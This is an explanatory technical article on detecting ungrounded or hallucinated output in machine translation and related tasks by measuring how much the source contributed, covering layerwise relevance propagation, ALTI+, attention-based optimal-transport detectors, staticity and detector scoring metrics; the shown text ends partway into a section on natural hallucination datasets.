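# Measuring reliance on the source to detect ungrounded text in translation, summarization, retrieval-augmented answers and agent tool use

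## What is ungrounded text, and what could reliance on the source reveal about it?

Machine translation systems sometimes produce a fluent sentence unrelated to their input. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) gives an example from a German-to-English system. The input, "Die Zimmer beziehen, die Fenster mit Aussicht öffnen, tief durchatmen, staunen", describes guests moving into their rooms, opening the windows onto the view, breathing deeply and marveling. The system translated this as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Researchers call such output a hallucination. Similar failures occur when a language model summarizes a document, answers a question from retrieved pages or reports what a software tool returned. One proposed way to detect these failures is to measure how much the input contributed to the output.

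A reader can't detect the error from the English sentence alone, because it is grammatical and, like the German line, would fit on a hotel's website. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023), a collection of annotated translations covering 18 language directions, excludes garbled translations because readers can recognize them without the source, whereas they can only detect a hallucination by comparing the translation with the source.

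Showing the source does not help a reader who cannot read it. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington on errors milder than the one above. Each visitor saw four Spanish messages with English translations, two of them faulty, and chose the picture that matched the Spanish. One message, "Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas" (I stepped on letters and signs in many languages), was translated as "Write letters and signs of many languages". The matching picture showed a floor with characters spread over it, and the other showed sticky notes on a wall. Visitors who knew no Spanish noticed no errors of any type, even clumsy English. Misleading translations led visitors with little or no Spanish to choose the right picture less often, but did not lower the accuracy of those with strong Spanish.

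Hallucinations are substantially rarer in translation than in summarization or question answering, according to *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023). They still occur in current systems. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), Bansal, Lewis and colleagues ran pandemic-related sentences in 36 languages through Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and three families of language models. The language models scored very low when translating into languages such as Dinka, which the researchers took as a sign of hallucination.

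### Grounded and true

The *source* is the text that an output should be based on, such as a sentence to translate, a document, a set of retrieved passages or a tool's output. A statement is *grounded* if the source supports it and *ungrounded* otherwise, whether or not the statement is true.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, formally distinguish support from correctness in question answering. They treat an answer as a set of claims and call the reference text R. An answer fails the support test if it contains any claim c for which R does not provide sufficient evidence (R ⊭ c). It fails the correctness test only if R contradicts some claim (R ⊨ ¬c) or if some specific claim, such as a date or a name, is false. A correct answer is therefore partly ungrounded if it adds a true detail that R neither supports nor contradicts.

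The same thing happens in translation. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, studied the output of language models at a commercial translation provider. In translating an English sentence about "the acceleration of its nuclear and ballistic missile program" into Dutch, a model added "van Noord-Korea" ("of North Korea"). The addition is ungrounded, even though the writer may well have meant North Korea, and Vasileva and Sim point out that it could be politically insensitive in some settings. They found additions like this, a couple of plausible words in an otherwise correct sentence, much harder to detect than the repetitive babble of older translation systems.

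A grounded statement can also be false. Bouke (2026) notes in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* that a check against the source will pass a sentence that faithfully repeats a wrong passage.

Usage of the word "hallucination" varies on exactly this point. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the term widened from output ungrounded in the input to output that is factually wrong. In this account it keeps the older sense: fluent output that the source does not support. Translation researchers usually mean something narrower still. Guerreiro and colleagues reserve it for output detached from the source, and sort such output into three types:

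- *fully detached*, like the sentence about the staff;
- *strongly detached*, where a fragment of the source survives. A complaint about ticket prices in Stockholm became "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station";
- *oscillatory*, where words or phrases repeat erroneously.

They do not count a mistranslated name, because it is a failed attempt to render something in the source. Annotators for *HalOmi* followed a similar rule, marking a word as hallucinated only if they could find no source word with a related meaning and no reasonable explanation of how a source word might have led to it.

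### How a model writes from a source

A translation model produces its output one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the system chooses one. The *prefix* is the part of the output that already exists at that step. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, write the probability of the t-th token as

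p(yₜ | x₁ … xₛ, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where the x's are the tokens of the source and the y's before position t are the prefix. Every choice therefore has two inputs. In the hotel example, once the prefix reads "The staff were very friendly and", ordinary English usage makes "helpful" a likely continuation whatever the German says.

Most translation systems of the past decade had an *encoder-decoder* design, which handles the source and the prefix separately. The encoder converts the whole source sentence into a series of vectors. The decoder writes the translation, and each of its layers draws on both those vectors and the prefix. With this separation, it is natural to ask how much each input contributed to a given prediction. Voita and colleagues assign a share to the source and a share to the prefix, and the two add up to 1 at every step. The source's share of the first token is 1, since no prefix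 exists yet. The next section explains the calculation.

After that the source's share declines. Voita and colleagues averaged over 1,000 English–French sentence pairs and found that the source mattered less as the translation grew longer, and much less for the end-of-sentence marker. They consider this unsurprising, because a longer prefix makes it clearer which part of the source comes next but requires more care to keep the translation fluent. A low source share late in a sentence therefore isn't enough to show that the text is ungrounded, and a detector has to compare a translation's source share with what is normal for sound translations.

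Large language models usually have a *decoder-only* design. They have no separate encoder, and everything they work from lies in a single stream of tokens. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, write the choice of the i-th response token as a draw from

p(· | c₁ … c_|C|, q₁ … q_|Q|, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

where the c's are the tokens of the supplied documents, the q's those of the user's question and the r's those of the response so far. The source is now just a range of positions in the stream. Whoever wants to measure its contribution must mark where it starts and ends, and must decide how to treat the other material in the prompt.

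Other material in the prompt can take the source's place. In *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024) gave language models five example translations before the sentence to translate. In one case, a model called Tower copied the English side of the first example. The actual source contributed only about a quarter as much as the German side of that example. The anomaly was visible in these contributions, but comparing only the source and the prefix would have left out the text that the model copied.

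*Parametric knowledge*, meaning what a model can say from its training without the source, is stored in the model's weights and has no position in the stream. A method that divides all the credit among input tokens therefore cannot assign any to it.

### From low contribution to a warning

Contribution-based detection assumes that if the source had little influence on an output, the output probably says things the source does not support. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) derives this idea from the definition of hallucinations as translations detached from the source, which implies that a low source contribution should identify them. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) had already reported supporting evidence from an artificial setting. Its experiment corrupted the start of a translation with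 a placeholder for an unknown word, which made the model hallucinate, and the source's contribution to the resulting text fell.

*Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) calls this the "Low Source Contribution Hypothesis" and discusses it alongside rival hypotheses. One rival is that a hallucinating model relies too heavily on a small subset of source tokens throughout the sentence. The total contribution of the source could then look normal, so a detector would have to examine how that contribution is distributed across the source tokens.

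All of these accounts infer *support* from *use*. The measurement concerns whether the source influenced the output (use), but the reader of a translation or summary wants to know whether the source says the same thing (support). The two can combine in four ways.

| | The source supports the output | The source does not support the output |
|---|---|---|
| **The model used the source** | "I stepped on letters and signs in many languages", for the Spanish museum message | "Write letters and signs of many languages", for the same message |
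| **The model did not use the source** | The model names an actor from memory, and a retrieved article happens to confirm it | "The staff were very friendly and helpful", for the line about rooms and windows |

A contribution measure gives the right answer in the top left and bottom right cells. In the top right cell it misses an error, because the mistranslated message kept the letters, the signs and the languages, and so was clearly shaped by the Spanish. Summaries fail in this way too. Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026) observe in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* that a model can attend to the correct words of a document and still misstate their meaning. In the bottom left cell the measure wrongly flags a sound answer.

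Research on citations has its own terms for whether a source supports an output and whether the model used that source. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls an attribution *corroborative* if it compares the information in the output with that in a source, and *contributive* if it identifies whether the output would have changed without the source. Anyone who can read both texts can check support, and the source would still corroborate the same words if a different model had written them. Use, however, depends on what one model computed on one occasion. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show how support and use differ when a model misreads a fact. A search for supporting passages may return nothing, while a contributive method should find the passage that the model misread.

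Citations can also mislead about which source a model used. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then added four words of that answer to the end of a Batman cartoon's plot summary, left the Ledger article in place and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary instead. The experiment shows that the citation was not reliable evidence of where the model got the name, though it does not show where the name came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and the model relied on the document to produce it.

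How well use can stand in for support depends on how often the two mismatched cells occur, which varies by task. Translation is a favourable case because a system that made no use of a German sentence would translate it correctly only by luck or because the wording is formulaic, so the bottom left cell should be nearly empty. Mistranslations do fall in the top right cell, but the narrow definition of hallucination excludes most of them. Part of the method's promise in translation therefore comes from the choice of what to detect. When the task is to answer a question about a famous film, the model may be correct without using the source, because it may have learned the answer in training.

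Bouke adds that a low or high estimate of use can itself be wrong, apart from the question of whether use shows support. One way to estimate use is to remove a passage and see whether the output becomes less likely. If two passages contain the same fact, removing either one may change little, so a grounded sentence can look independent of both. An ungrounded sentence on the same topic as the source can become less likely after the removal, because the topic alone made its wording more likely.

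### How researchers score a detector

A detector gives each output a suspicion score, and its operator picks a threshold above which it raises a flag. Suppose that a detector examines 1,000 translations, of which 100 are hallucinated, and that one choice of threshold produces these invented counts:

| | Hallucinated | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 720 | 730 |
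| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of hallucinations that the detector catches, here 90 of 100. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are hallucinations, here 90 of 270, or 33%. Because recall here is exactly 90%, 33% is also the detector's *precision at 90% recall*. Researchers can compare detectors fairly by measuring their precision at the same recall. Precision also depends on how common hallucinations are in the material, a problem covered in a later section.

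The *false positive rate* is the share of sound items that the detector flags. Valjakka and colleagues write it as FP/(FP + TN), false positives divided by all sound items, which gives 180/900, or 20%. The *specificity* is the share of sound items that pass, here 80%.

*Balanced accuracy* is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, here (90% + 80%)/2 = 85%. Ordinary accuracy can be misleading when most texts are faithful. Of the CNN/DailyMail news summaries that Onyshchuk and colleagues used, 89.8% were faithful, so a detector that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 89.8% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing.

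*AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one:

AUC = Pr[f(u⁺) > f(u⁻)]

Here f is the suspicion score, u⁺ is a hallucinated item and u⁻ is a sound one. The 1,000 translations above contain 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one hallucinated and one sound translation. An AUC of 0.85 would mean the detector orders 76,500 of them correctly, while guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

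A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. Dale and colleagues tested detectors on 3,415 German-to-English translations that earlier methods had picked out as suspicious. A simple score based on the translation model's confidence reached an AUC of 0.935 for fully detached hallucinations. With the threshold set to catch 90% of these hallucinations, only 31% of the flagged translations were fully detached.

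## How is the source's contribution to a translated word calculated?

Most current translation systems are *transformers*, networks that hold a vector (a list of several hundred numbers) for every token and update these vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, *attention* blocks mix the vectors, so each token's new vector combines the old vectors of many others. After the last layer, the vector that determines the next word contains some information from every source and prefix token. To find the source's share, researchers have to trace that mixture back to the inputs. Layerwise relevance propagation works backwards from the prediction. A newer method, ALTI+, measures the mixing in each layer and multiplies the results. Other detectors skip the tracing and use attention weights, which are easier to obtain but do not measure contribution.

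### Layerwise relevance propagation

*Layerwise relevance propagation* (LRP) comes from computer vision, where it shows how much each pixel of an image added to a network's output. Voita and colleagues adapted it to the transformer. The calculation begins with the score that the translation model gives its top-ranked next token. LRP treats this score as a fixed amount of *relevance* and distributes it over the *neurons*, the individual numbers in the vectors, one layer at a time until it reaches the input tokens. The total never changes, a rule known as the conservation principle:

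f = … = Σᵢ Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Σᵢ Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = … = Σᵢ Rᵢ⁽¹⁾

Here f is the score and Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the relevance of neuron i in layer l. Because of this rule, the relevance that reaches an input token is its share of the prediction. Many other methods rate the importance of individual tokens without a fixed total, so their ratings don't show how the source as a whole compares with the prefix.

To move down one layer, each neuron j passes all its relevance to the neurons that feed into it:

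Rᵢ←ⱼ = vᵢⱼ · Rⱼ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾, where Σᵢ vᵢⱼ = 1

The relevance of neuron i is the sum of everything it receives in this way. The fractions vᵢⱼ depend on how much each lower neuron added to the value of neuron j. If neuron i has the value xᵢ and its connection to j has the weight wᵢⱼ, it added zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, which can be positive or negative. Voita and colleagues used the αβ-rule, which treats positive and negative amounts separately:

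Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ · (α · zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ + β · zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻), where α + β = 1

In this formula, zᵢⱼ⁺ is zᵢⱼ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, zⱼ⁺ is the sum of the positive amounts, and the terms with a minus sign are the negative counterparts. The study set α = 1 and β = 0, so only positive amounts count. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 0.6 and its three inputs added 3, 1 and −2. The positive total is 4, so the first input receives 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.45, the second receives 0.15 and the third receives nothing.

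The rule works for operations that add up weighted inputs. Some parts of a transformer, such as the softmax function, which turns attention scores into weights that sum to 1, do not have this form. Voita and colleagues replaced these with a straight-line approximation (a first-order Taylor expansion) and then applied the same rule.

The conservation principle ensures that the shares add up to the total, but more than one way of dividing the total satisfies it. Voita and colleagues also tried α = β = ½, which gives negative amounts equal weight, and rejected it because the resulting heatmaps showed no reasonable pattern. A source share such as 0.6 therefore depends partly on a convention for dividing the total, and is most useful for comparing one translation with another under the same settings.

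An encoder-decoder model needs one more step, because it is not a single stack of layers. Every decoder layer contains a *cross-attention* block, which brings in the vectors that the encoder produced from the source. As relevance moves down through the decoder, part of it leaks into the encoder at each of these blocks. LRP collects the leaked relevance and passes it down through the encoder's layers to the source tokens, while the remainder ends up on the prefix. After scaling the total to 1, the two shares for output token t are

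Rₜ(source) = Σᵢ Rₜ(xᵢ) and Rₜ(prefix) = Σⱼ Rₜ(yⱼ), with Rₜ(source) + Rₜ(prefix) = 1

where the second sum covers the output tokens before position t.

Using this measure, Voita and colleagues found that the source's share falls as the output grows, as described in the previous section. They then shuffled the French sentences in their evaluation set, so that the model had to continue the beginning of a sentence unrelated to the source. The source's share dropped sharply at every position, even when the unrelated prefix was a single token. The remaining source contribution was also spread over many source tokens instead of being concentrated on a few.

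The size of the drop depended on training. Translation models usually learn by continuing correct translations, so they get no training in recovering from their own mistakes. Minimum risk training instead scores complete sentences that the model generated. In Voita and colleagues' comparison, the model trained this way kept the highest source share after a random prefix. Earlier research had found that this training reduces hallucinations, which fits the idea that hallucination involves too much reliance on the prefix. Models trained on more data also relied more on the source.

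### ALTI+: splitting each layer's output

*ALTI* stands for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* extended it from encoders to complete encoder-decoder models under the name ALTI+. Its starting point is that an attention block only adds up transformed vectors, so its output can be written as a sum with one part for each input token:

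x̃ᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢ(xⱼ) + ε

Here x̃ᵢ is the output vector at position i, Tᵢ(xⱼ) is the part that came from token j, and ε contains constant terms that belong to no token. Each part includes the attention weight, the transformation that the block applies to the vector, and the rescaling that follows. The block also adds the token's own previous vector back to its output through a *residual connection*, and this vector counts towards that token's part.

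A part contributes more the closer it lies to the complete output vector. ALTI+ measures closeness by Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers:

dᵢⱼ = ‖x̃ᵢ − Tᵢ(xⱼ)‖₁

It then converts the distances into shares that add up to 1:

cᵢⱼ = max(0, ‖x̃ᵢ‖₁ − dᵢⱼ) / Σₖ max(0, ‖x̃ᵢ‖₁ − dᵢₖ)

The term ‖x̃ᵢ‖₁ is the distance from the output vector to zero, so the numerator is how much closer part j is to the output than a zero vector is. A part that points away from the output gets a share of 0.

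Suppose, as a toy example, that the output vector for a translated word is (4,2), the sum of (3,1) from source token A, (1,0) from source token B and (0,1) from the prefix. The distance from (4,2) to zero is 4 + 2 = 6. Token A's part is at a distance of 1 + 1 = 2 from the output, so its numerator is 6 − 2 = 4. The other two parts are each at a distance of 5, so each has a numerator of 1. The source's share is (4 + 1)/6 = 0.83.

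Suppose the next word has the same output vector, but the parts are now (1,0), (0,0) and (3,2). Most of the vector comes from the prefix, and the source's share is only 1/6, or about 0.17.

| Input | Part of word 1 | Distance to (4,2) | Share | Part of word 2 | Distance to (4,2) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source token A | (3,1) | 2 | 4/6 | (1,0) | 5 | 1/6 |
| Source token B | (1,0) | 5 | 1/6 | (0,0) | 6 | 0 |
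| Prefix | (0,1) | 5 | 1/6 | (3,2) | 1 | 5/6 |

A real model has several layers, and the inputs to a higher layer are themselves mixtures. ALTI+ handles this by multiplying shares along every path from an input to an output and adding up the paths. Suppose that a decoder layer takes 0.7 of its output from the encoder's first position and 0.1 from its second, and that a certain source word supplied 0.8 of the first position's vector and 0.3 of the second's. The word's contribution through these two paths is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.59. For the whole encoder, with the shares of each layer arranged in a matrix C, this amounts to matrix multiplication:

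C_enc = C⁽ᴸ⁾ · C⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ · … · C⁽¹⁾

In the decoder, source material can reach the vector for the next word by two routes. Cross-attention brings it in directly at each layer. It can also come through the vectors at earlier output positions, which took up source material in lower layers. ALTI+ counts both:

R⁽ˡ⁾(source) = C⁽ˡ⁾(prefix) · R⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾(source) + C⁽ˡ⁾(encoder) · C_enc

The last term is the direct route, and it is the only term in the first layer. The term before it is the indirect route. For the prefix tokens, the method multiplies the C⁽ˡ⁾(prefix) matrices of all the decoder layers. Since the shares in every layer sum to 1, the source and prefix totals for a word also sum to 1, as in LRP.

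ALTI+ skips the decoder's feed-forward blocks, which transform each vector separately after attention has mixed them, and the final softmax, which turns the last vector into word probabilities. It therefore estimates what went into the last vector but can't show why that vector made one word more likely than another. LRP doesn't have this limitation because it starts from the score of a particular word.

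A token's true contribution is unknown, so researchers test such methods indirectly. *Towards Opening the Black Box* compared its cross-attention shares with human word alignments for 508 German–English sentence pairs, checking whether the source word with the largest share was the one a person would link to the translated word. The error rate was 38.8%, against 47.7% for raw attention weights. This is encouraging but not conclusive because, as the paper warns, a faithful explanation need not resemble a human alignment. It may help a model to use a source word other than the one a person would pick.

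The typical source share also differs between languages. When a multilingual model translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa, for which it had little training data, the source contributed much less than it did for French or Spanish. A threshold chosen for French would wrongly flag many Zulu translations. *Towards Opening the Black Box* suggests that the model may treat a prefix in a poorly learned language somewhat like a corrupted one.

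### From words to a sentence score

Both methods produce a share for each output token, whereas a detector usually needs one number for the whole translation. In their 2022 study, Dale and colleagues added up the ALTI+ contributions of all source tokens to each output token and then averaged over the T output tokens:

ALTI = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ Rₜ(xᵢ)

In the toy example, the average is (0.83 + 0.17)/2 = 0.5, which doesn't show that the second word is almost entirely detached from the source. Dale and colleagues suggest this may be why the score works much better for translations in which nearly every word is hallucinated than for hallucinations in general.

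Examples from the HalOmi collection show the same problem in English-to-Spanish translation. Dale and colleagues report a score of 0.64 for a correct translation of a sentence about the entertainer Larry Grayson. The translation of a sentence about Newt Gingrich, "Former U.S. Speaker of the House", also scored 0.64, although the annotators marked two of its words, "de Representantes" ("of Representatives"), as hallucinated. The score was 0.23 for a fragment containing only a letter and a timestamp, which was translated as a sentence about a social security bill.

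Inspecting words one by one would avoid the averaging, but a token's source share also depends on its place in the word. Dale and colleagues note that a token that only completes a word tends to draw less on the source than other tokens do. Once the model has written "hallucin", the prefix already makes the ending likely, so a low source share for the ending may not mean that the model invented the word.

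The same table of contributions can also reveal what a translation has left out. For this purpose Dale and colleagues introduced a reversed version, *ALTI-T*, which measures how much the model used each source token, on average, over the course of the translation. For S source tokens it can be written as

ALTI-T = (1/S) Σᵢ Σₜ Rₜ(xᵢ)

One source text in HalOmi has two sentences, one about the discovery of a tomb in 1922 and one about how few other tombs had escaped robbery. The translation contained only the first sentence. Its ordinary ALTI score was an unremarkable 0.56, because the words it contained came from the source, but its ALTI-T score was 0.29. The translation about Newt Gingrich, which omitted nothing, had an ALTI-T score of 0.87.

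Written this way, ALTI-T equals the ordinary score multiplied by T/S, the ratio of the output's length to the source's. The published examples fit this relationship. "Kemet.", which the model left unchanged, scored 0.69 on both measures. "Bye," became the longer "Hasta luego, amigo." and scored 0.58 on ALTI but 1.02 on ALTI-T, so ALTI-T can exceed 1 and is not a share. For a whole sentence, then, ALTI-T adds only information about length. The totals for individual source tokens can help identify which token is missing from the translation. In the toy example, token A contributed 4/6 + 1/6 = 0.83 over the two words and token B only 0.17, so the translation may have omitted B.

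### Why an attention weight is not a contribution

Attention weights seem to be an easy way to estimate the source's contribution, because the model already computes them. At each step, a cross-attention block assigns every source token a weight between 0 and 1, and many studies have treated a large weight as a sign that the token mattered.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, showed why that can be wrong. They wrote the output of an attention block as

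yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is the transformed vector of token j. What token j adds to the output is the product of the two. A large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing.

In BERT, a Transformer language model that reads text without generating it, the marker that separates two passages often receives a very large attention weight. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker's vectors were shorter where its weights were larger, so the two largely cancelled out. This supports an earlier suggestion that attention to such markers is a way of doing nothing, since the weights have to sum to 1 and the model can place them where they have little effect.

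In NLLB, the multilingual translation model behind HalOmi, Dale and colleagues found that most attention heads (parallel attention units within a layer) placed about 75% of their weight on the source's end-of-sentence marker. The encoder's vector for this marker was roughly ten times smaller than those for other tokens. Suppose the marker has a weight of 0.75 and a transformed vector of length 0.1, and an ordinary word has the remaining weight of 0.25 and a transformed vector of length 1. The marker then adds a vector of length 0.075 and the word adds one of length 0.25, so the word has more than three times the marker's effect with a third of its weight.

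*Towards Opening the Black Box* found that in almost every decoder layer, the more attention went to the source's end marker, the more the residual connection, which carries material from the prefix, contributed. Cross-attention weights over the source always sum to 1, even when the source contributes almost nothing to the block's output, so they can't show that its total contribution was low. An attention-based detector has to look for an unusual distribution of weights instead.

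The attribution methods also disagree somewhat about the end marker. ALTI+ assigned it almost no contribution in cross-attention, whereas Voita and colleagues found with LRP that it influenced the translation much more than other source tokens did. The findings may be compatible, because LRP traced relevance back to the input token, and the marker can affect the vectors of other words inside the encoder. Still, the difference is a reason not to treat either method's figures as direct measurements.

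### Detecting unusual attention with optimal transport

In *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022) averaged the cross-attention weights from the last decoder layer over all attention heads and output tokens. The result, π, is the share of attention each source token received over the whole translation. In a sound translation, attention should move through the source sentence and reach most of its words. Earlier studies found that hallucinating models often concentrate attention on a few uninformative tokens.

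To measure how unusual π is, the method uses *optimal transport*, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another as efficiently as possible. If each distribution is pictured as a row of piles of earth, the distance between them is the least work needed to rearrange the first row into the second.

The simpler version, *Wass-to-Unif*, compares π with a uniform distribution u, which gives every source token the same attention. It charges the same price for moving earth to any other pile, so the distance is just the amount that has to move:

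s = ½ ‖π − u‖₁

If a source has four tokens with attention (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05), the uniform distribution would give each token 0.25. The first token is 0.6 above that and the other three are each 0.2 below it, so the score is ½(0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.6. A higher score is more suspicious.

Perfectly even attention is an arbitrary standard, however. The other version, *Wass-to-Data*, compares π with the attention in good translations by the same model. Guerreiro and colleagues stored the distributions for 250,000 translations that an automatic quality measure had rated highly. For each new translation, the method selects up to 1,000 stored ones whose length differs by at most 10%, calculates the distance to each and averages the four smallest:

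s = ¼ Σ W₁(π, r), over the four nearest stored distributions r

W₁ also depends on how far the attention moves. Shifting 0.6 of the attention from the first token to the second gives a W₁ of 0.6, while shifting it to the fourth gives 1.8. Using only the nearest examples makes sense because sound translations vary, and a new one needs to resemble only some of them.

A combined detector, *Wass-Combo*, uses the distance from uniform if it is above the 99.9th percentile for good translations, and otherwise uses the distance from the stored examples. Checking the distance from uniform first saves time because it is much quicker to calculate.

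The method depends heavily on where a model normally places its attention. If three quarters of the weight always goes to the end marker, even sound translations are far from uniform, and the informative differences are in the remaining quarter. The method worked well on the German-to-English model that Guerreiro and colleagues developed it for, but it performed close to chance in the HalOmi study, and removing the end marker from the calculation helped little. The results also depend on the layer. Onyshchuk and colleagues repeated a distance-from-uniform calculation at all six decoder layers of the German-to-English model and found that it detected fully detached translations considerably better at the second to fifth layers than at the last.

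### Does the contribution change from word to word?

Averaging over the output removes any information about the order in which source words are used. A translation model, like a human translator, normally uses different source words at different points in a sentence. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* examined whether the model stops shifting between source words when it hallucinates.

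The study took English sentences that a model translated reasonably well into Chinese and damaged them by deleting letters, capitalizing words or inserting a token at the beginning. It kept 2,200 cases in which the new translation had almost nothing in common with the original one. Unexpectedly, the source's share, as measured by LRP, was slightly higher in these hallucinations than in the original translations, by about 0.1.

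This conflicts with what Voita and colleagues found for random prefixes and with the similar experiment in *Towards Opening the Black Box*. Both of those experiments used altered prefixes, whereas here the researchers damaged the source and the model wrote its own prefix. A low source share may therefore be typical of a model misled by an odd prefix without being a sign of hallucination in general. Artificial cases can't show how common a low source share is among natural hallucinations, which the next section covers.

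The pattern over time did distinguish the two groups. *Source contribution staticity* measures how little the contributions change as the translation proceeds. Each output token t has a list of contributions from the source tokens, (Rₜ(x₁), Rₜ(x₂), …). The method cuts the output into segments of k tokens, averages the lists within each segment to obtain R̄₁, R̄₂ and so on, and compares neighbouring segments by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists with identical proportions:

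sₖ = average over m of cos(R̄ₘ, R̄ₘ₊₁)

Suppose there are three source tokens and k = 1. If the contributions are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for one word and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) for the next, the similarity is 0.17/0.66 = 0.26. If they are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for both words, it is 1. Cosine similarity ignores the size of the lists, so staticity does not depend on whether the source's total share is high or low. Staticity can therefore identify a model that uses the source heavily but keeps relying on the same few words. In the damaged sentences, those words tended to be at the beginning.

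Staticity can be calculated from attention weights as well as from LRP contributions, and the study compared the two by measuring the difference between hallucinated and original translations in standard deviations. With LRP, repetitive hallucinations were more static than the originals by 3.16 standard deviations and fluent ones by 2.16. With attention weights, repetitive hallucinations were more static by 1.92 standard deviations, but fluent ones, which are more likely to mislead a reader, wrongly appeared less static than the originals by 1.10.

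Attention is not always misleading in this respect. Onyshchuk and colleagues found that it moved less from one output token to the next in naturally occurring German-to-English hallucinations (an average distance of 0.082) than in correct translations (0.124). This does not directly contradict the other result, because their hallucinations included repetitive ones and they used a different model and language pair.

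### Cost and access

The methods differ in how much of the model they need and how long they take.

| Method | What it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | The weights and internal values of the whole network | A separate backward calculation for every output token |
| ALTI+ | The weights and internal values of the attention blocks in all layers | Lower than LRP |
| Wass-to-Unif | Cross-attention weights from one layer | Under half a second for 3,415 translations |
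| Wass-to-Data | The same, plus stored attention from good translations | A little over four minutes for 3,415 translations |
| Staticity | Source contributions for every output token | Mostly the cost of obtaining the contributions |

Guerreiro and colleagues measured the times for optimal transport on a large server without a graphics processor. Dale and colleagues chose ALTI+ over LRP for their detector because LRP takes more computation. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations* used LRP but reduced the computation by cutting source sentences off at 40 tokens and following relevance only through the ten most recent output tokens. These limits suit single sentences better than long documents, where the relevant passage may come long after the fortieth token.

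Wass-to-Data also requires good translations, which is a problem for languages with few resources. To test it on HalOmi, Dale and colleagues translated a million sentences from each language and discarded the worst by several automatic criteria, leaving about 600,000 for each direction. These criteria are less reliable for low-resource languages. Guerreiro and colleagues report that fewer than 100,000 translations can be enough.

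All five methods need access to the internals of the model that wrote the translation. A company can apply them to a system it runs itself, but a customer who receives only the finished text from an online service cannot. Likelihood contrast, which a later section covers, needs only the probabilities the model assigns to the same output with and without the source.

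## Does low source contribution find real hallucinations in translation?

A low source contribution is a good sign that a translation has nothing to do with its source, but a much weaker sign that the model has invented only part of it. In tests across many languages, the model's confidence detected hallucinations better on average than source contribution did.

### Early tests on induced hallucinations

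Hallucinations are rare in ordinary text, so early researchers provoked them. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) described a way to make translation systems produce output "completely untethered from the source material". According to *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, the researchers inserted a random token into the source sentence and plotted the attention of a recurrent network, a design that transformers have since replaced. When it hallucinated, the network seemed to rely on the same few source tokens throughout the sentence.

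The prefix experiments described earlier, by Voita and colleagues and in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, instead provoked the model with an odd prefix. The source's share fell in both, but this may only show how a model reacts to such a prefix. A lower average for a group of altered translations also doesn't show that a threshold can separate individual hallucinations from ordinary output.

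Induced and natural hallucinations can also have different causes. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt) linked hallucinations induced by altering a source sentence to rare training examples, which models tend to memorize. It traced detached and repetitive hallucinations from unaltered sentences to particular patterns of noise in the training data. A detector that works for one kind may therefore fail for the other.

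### A dataset of natural hallucinations

Guerreiro and colleagues collected hallucinations that a model produced without provocation. They trained a standard transformer on two thirds of a set of 5.8 million German–English sentence pairs and had it translate the German side of the rest. This yielded 1.8 million translations, according to Dale and colleagues. Guerreiro and colleagues removed noisy sentence pairs and worked with the remaining 1.3 million or so.

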